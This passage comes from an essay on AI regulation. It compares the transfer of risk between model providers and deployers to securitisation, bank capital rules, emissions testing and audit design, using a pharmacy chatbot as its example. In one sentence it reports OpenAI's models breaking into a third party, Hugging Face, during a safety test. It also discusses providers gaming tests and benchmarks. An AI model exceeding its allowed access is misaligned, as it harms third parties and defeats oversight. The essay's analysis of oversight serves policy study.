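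If the loans in a £100 million deal lose £4 million, a sponsor with a vertical interest loses £200,000, while one with a £5 million horizontal interest loses the whole £4 million. If the loans lose £20 million, the sponsors lose £1 million and £5 million respectively. The horizontal interest gives the sponsor a much stronger reason to avoid ordinary losses, but no reason to care how far losses exceed £5 million.

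The rule changed lending. *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2018) compared loans on offices, shops and apartment buildings in deals that had to follow the rule with loans in exempt deals. Under the rule, the share of a property's value that borrowers could borrow was 3.6 percentage points lower, and loans ran into trouble less often than similar loans in exempt deals. Interest rates were also about 0.47 percentage points higher, so borrowers bore some of the cost of making loans safer. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* also found a lower probability of default, along with slower growth in credit.

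The rule also had gaps. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that it exempts a class of home loans whose definition includes no minimum down payment. In *The Loan Syndications and Trading Assoc. v. SEC* (2018), available on Justia, an appeals court held that certain fund managers were not "securitizers" and need not keep any risk. Their funds buy company loans on the open market and sell securities backed by them. The managers choose the loans but never own them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Half Trillion Dollar Ruling* explains. A law that put duties on whoever "supplies" an AI model could similarly miss a firm that selects and combines other companies' models.

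Keeping the risk is also not enough. The banks behind the conduits kept nearly all of it but held too little capital to cover it.

A 5% share would be far too small for the pharmacy's chatbot. The new version saves the provider £2,000 and costs the other parties £6,000. If the provider had to pay 5% of their losses, it would pay £300 and still come out £1,700 ahead. It would prefer the old version only if its share exceeded a third. The right share depends on how much the provider saves by shifting harm, so no single percentage would suit every product.

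### Counting what a firm controls

Another approach is to widen the test boundary so that the firm's score includes the risk. Before 2010, an American bank had to put a securitisation vehicle on its balance sheet only if it bore more than half of the vehicle's expected risks and rewards, and many vehicles were exempt even from that rule. Banks sold expected-loss notes on their conduits that were just large enough to keep the banks below the threshold.

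New accounting standards replaced the numerical line with two criteria: whether the bank could direct the activities that most affected the vehicle's results, and whether it might have to absorb significant losses. Dou, Ryan and Xie (2018), in *The Real Effects of FAS 166/167*, estimate that this brought $811 billion of assets onto banks' balance sheets, or 5.6% of all bank assets. Regulators then counted those assets in the capital ratios.

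Banks reacted by moving other risks out. Dou and colleagues studied about 4.7 million mortgage applications to 973 banks. A bank that had to take vehicles worth 10% of its assets back onto its books later reduced its mortgage holdings by about 3.15% of its assets. Only 0.55 points of this came from approving fewer loans, and the other 2.6 came from selling more of them into the less regulated "shadow" banking system. The banks' accounts had become more accurate, but much of the risk had moved to places where regulators saw less of it.

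Ahn, Bonsall and colleagues (2020) found in *Have SFAS 166 and SFAS 167 improved the financial reporting for securitizations?* that some banks, particularly those short of capital, instead gave up control of securitised loans, handing their management to other firms so that the loans could stay off their books. This was legal and within the intent of the rules. Shareholders seem to have believed that the risk had left too, because they no longer treated such loans as adding to the bank's risk. The regulators had expected some vehicles to be built to avoid the new standards, and HousingWire reported that they proposed to give themselves the power to count a vehicle anyway if the bank really bore its risk.

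An AI rule on this pattern would count harm in deployers' products towards the provider's safety record wherever the provider keeps control, for instance by updating the model, running the filters and being able to cut a customer off. A provider could escape the rule by giving up that control and releasing the model's weights for anyone to download.

Makers of open-weight models cannot monitor what people do with a downloaded copy, but they can test more before release, while they can still decide whether to release the model. They could publish how it behaves with its safeguards removed and after ordinary fine-tuning, since people will do both. Duties that require monitoring would then fall on whoever runs the copy. If open-weight makers had no duties at all, a provider could shed responsibility by publishing its weights, much as the banks did by handing over their loans.

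### A crude measure beside a refined one

After the crisis, international regulators also supplemented the risk-weighted capital ratio with a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum for capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights. This makes it harder for a bank to look safe by choosing assets whose risk weights are too low.

Suppose a bank holds £900 million of government bonds weighted at zero and £100 million of company loans weighted at 100%. An 8% risk-weighted rule requires £8 million of capital, and adding a 3% leverage ratio raises the requirement to £30 million. The bank then has far more capital to absorb losses, but it can also replace £275 million of its bonds with company loans without needing any more. Once it holds £375 million of loans, the risk-weighted rule also requires £30 million, and any further risk again requires more capital.

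*The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) found that European banks bound by a leverage ratio raised their risk-weighted assets, as a share of total assets, by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than they otherwise would have. In simulations, the extra capital more than offset this added risk, and the banks' chance of distress fell significantly. It still fell when the simulated banks took on three times as much extra risk.

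American results are less encouraging. Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, compared the 15 largest banks, which had to meet a new leverage rule, with the next 18. The yields on the covered banks' securities, a sign of their riskiness, rose by about 0.40 percentage points relative to those of the other banks. The shift began when regulators settled the rule in 2014, four years before it took effect. Overall bank risk did not rise, but Choi and colleagues conclude that the rule was "only partially effective" because it limited borrowing without making the banks safer. Both studies find that a crude measure shifts risk and that its benefits at least offset the shift, but they differ on whether there was a net benefit.

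The timing of a test also matters. Balke (2019), in *Leverage Ratio*, found that some European banks hid their true leverage on quarter-end reporting days. An AI provider that knows its test date could similarly tighten its filters for the week of the test.

American regulators have since loosened the leverage rule for the largest banks, with the change taking effect in April 2026. OCC (2025), a notice from one of the agencies responsible, says the aim is to make the leverage standard a backstop to the risk-weighted rules, so that banks have less reason to avoid low-risk business. American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks* reports that the change lowers required capital by less than 2% for the parent companies but by 28% for some of their subsidiary banks. *US regulator should raise not lower big bank capital requirements*, a post on the blog Money and Banking,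 objects that the leverage and risk-weighted ratios should complement each other, because each covers risks the other misses.

For the pharmacy's chatbot, a second measure might be the share of customers who still need a pharmacist afterwards. This is crude because it counts trivial and dangerous questions equally. The provider could lower that share by having the model answer everything confidently, but that would raise the number of harmful answers. The provider could improve both measures at once only by giving more good answers, or by shifting harm to where neither measure detects it, such as onto people who don't realise the advice was bad.

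### Testing on the road

The European Union has required on-road emissions tests for new car models since 2017. The car carries portable instruments through ordinary traffic, so software that recognises a laboratory no longer helps it pass. But the test applies only within set ranges of temperature and altitude, and at first it allowed diesel cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

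The equivalent for AI is to test deployers' finished products without warning, through ordinary customer accounts. A tester would ask the pharmacy's chatbot about doses and score the answer along with any later help from staff. This avoids reading real customers' conversations.

A small random sample of products would be enough to find a common problem. If 10% of deployers had left out the safety instructions that a provider recommends, a random sample of 30 products would have a 96% chance of including at least one without those instructions. Estimating how much harm resulted would take a much larger sample.

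### Reserve pools

Carbon registries hold back a share of each project's credits in a common pool. If credits later fail, for example because a protected forest burns, the registries cancel credits from the pool to cover the loss.

Suppose ten forests earn 100 credits each and the registry keeps 20 from each. The resulting pool of 200 credits can cover one or two forests burning down completely. If a drought destroyed three, the pool would be 100 credits short. The pool also doesn't help with an inflated baseline, like the one in the earlier forest example, because no trees have burned.

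A compensation fund that AI providers paid into could pay a patient whose clinic had gone bankrupt, which no benchmark can do. But a single fault in a popular model could harm customers of thousands of deployers in the same week, leaving the fund with many claims at once. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) raises this problem for insurers, because so many products share the same few models. The fund would also have to charge careless providers more, or careful providers would subsidize them.

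### Floors for both firms, and a label

A minimum safety standard for deployers alone might backfire, so a regulator has good reason to set one for the provider too, high enough to stop the provider from cutting back on safety.

Small deployers would object to the cost. The pharmacy chain can probably afford its own £10,000 safety study, but a single village pharmacy might not be able to. Exempting small firms would leave their customers with the risk and give larger companies a reason to sell through small ones. A better rule would let a deployer rely on the provider's result if it uses the tested configuration unchanged, and otherwise require it to test only what it changes. If the provider spent £200,000 on a test kit that 1,000 deployers could each run for £500, the total would be £700,000, compared with £10 million for separate studies.

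None of this works unless the deployer knows which configuration was tested. A short label could list the model version, system prompt, filters, tools, languages, length of the test conversations and types of harm left out. The provider already has this information, so writing it down would take almost no work. If a provider wants to keep a filter's exact wording secret, it could disclose only that the filter was on during testing and whether customers get it too.

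The law should specify the contents of such a label, because companies will tend to be vague if they can choose them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, and several measured risk relative to competitors. A policy that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%, so much of the vagueness was avoidable.

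Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, or by keeping its promises too vague to break. A legal duty to fill in fixed fields would remove the temptation to write a weaker or vaguer policy.

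### Safety cases that include the deployer

A label describes the test but does not explain why the product is safe enough. In aviation and nuclear power, firms often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, with evidence for each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same for advanced AI models. The reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In the paper's example, the developer must show that the system's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million per year, and must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a set margin.

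Their proposal concerns catastrophic risks, and their definition of a developer excludes firms that build products on someone else's model. To catch a risk transfer, the provider and the deployer would each have to write part of the case and check that the parts fit. Suppose the provider assumes that a pharmacist reviews any advice about doses, while the deployer, a pharmacy, assumes that the model gives correct doses. Each assumption sounds reasonable alone, but comparing them shows that each firm is relying on the other and nobody is checking the doses. The pharmacy would then have to hire the reviewers, or the provider would have to show that the model is safe without them.

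Providers worry about being blamed for uses they could not have foreseen. A joint safety case gives them a fair defence because it records which uses they considered and what they knew at the time. The defence should weaken as a provider learns more. If its monitoring shows that a tenth of its traffic comes from people asking about medicines, it can no longer call that use unforeseen, even if its terms prohibit it.

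Safety cases have critics even in the industries that use them. Buhl and colleagues cite complaints that safety cases create false assurance because good ones are very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. A long safety case that nobody outside the two firms checks might be worse than a short label.

### Audits that follow the product

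Someone independent therefore has to check the claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with access to confidential information regularly audit the leading AI companies. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all advanced AI. The second, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more access to confidential information and relies less on what the company says. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

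Current practice is some way behind even the second level. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to examine a model before release, often through a single connection with a usage limit. Companies grant access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". Testers may therefore hesitate to ask for evidence from a company's customers.

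Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The need for this became clear that month, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a third party, during a safety test with no deployer involved. But most of the evidence that Brundage and colleagues list, such as model internals, training records and staff interviews, comes from inside the AI company. An audit for transferred risk would also need to test a random sample of customers' products and collect their complaints, staff hours and incident records.

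Both kinds of evidence are confidential. To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict agreement, and publishing a shortened report. That report should still state the audit's scope and the harms it left out, since customers need those most. Deployers' records can contain patients' or customers' private details, but auditors mostly need totals, such as the number of notes that staff corrected before and after an update.

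An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding that the pharmacy's chatbot is safe "with the dose filter on" would lapse when someone switched the filter off. Without that rule, a deployer could keep showing customers a clean report after the product had changed.

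The company being audited usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing such payments, imposing waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and creating a body to audit the auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A public body could hire auditors with money from a levy on providers, though it would need enough expertise to choose well.

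### When firms game the new measure

Every measure proposed here could become a target in its turn. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how a benchmark loses its value. They write a model's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ B

where B is the benchmark's validity. If B halves, the noise doubles. Each question adds to B according to how well its difficulty matches current models, multiplied by (1 − z), where z is how far developers have been able to prepare for it. A perfectly chosen question with z = 0.8 keeps only a fifth of its value.

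Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping test questions secret and replacing them regularly, while publishing how the test works and who runs it. Good new questions are expensive. One tester told Axios that a realistic cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Esposito and Zhang expect private firms to spend too little on benchmarks because the benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for them, so they call for public money.

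Keeping test questions secret deals with leaks but not with harm outside the test boundary. To address that harm, an auditor can keep secret which harm it will measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker puts every hour into the task the employer measures. If the employer can measure only one of two tasks but chooses it by coin toss after the work is finished, an hour on either task brings the same expected bonus. A worker who dislikes risk will then split the hours equally, because neglecting a task might mean losing most of the bonus.

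An auditor could likewise choose at random each year whether to measure harmful answers, declined questions or staff corrections, and whether to measure them in the provider's own app or in its customers' products. The provider would have to manage all of them. The method works only for harms on the list, so the list needs to include suggestions from deployers, users and others who see the results, such as the pharmacy's local doctors.

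### Liability that a contract cannot remove

Measurement changes behaviour only if bad results have consequences for the provider. European law already stops a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but firms in the supply chain can still cap what they owe each other. A stronger rule would void those caps for faults in the tested configuration. In the missing-allergy case, if the software company had changed nothing and the fault lay in the model, the company could then recover the full £500,000 instead of £60,000.

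Because this applies only to the tested configuration, a deployer that rewrote the instructions or switched off the filter would be responsible for the results. That answers much of the objection providers would raise, that they would become insurers of every customer. If providers responded by testing very few configurations, the label would at least show customers that nobody had vouched for the product they were buying.

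Some providers may accept more liability without a law requiring it. Tomei and colleagues report that AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities to maintain sales. But Anthropic and OpenAI's published indemnities do not cover injuries to patients, who take no part in the bargaining. This gap is the main reason for a rule that the contracting parties cannot waive.

Small deployers would gain most from such a rule when the provider can prevent the fault more cheaply than they can, even if they pay a higher price for the system. If the fault could cause a disaster too large for the provider and its insurers to pay for, the threat of liability adds little, and regulators would have to rely on requirements that apply before the model is released.
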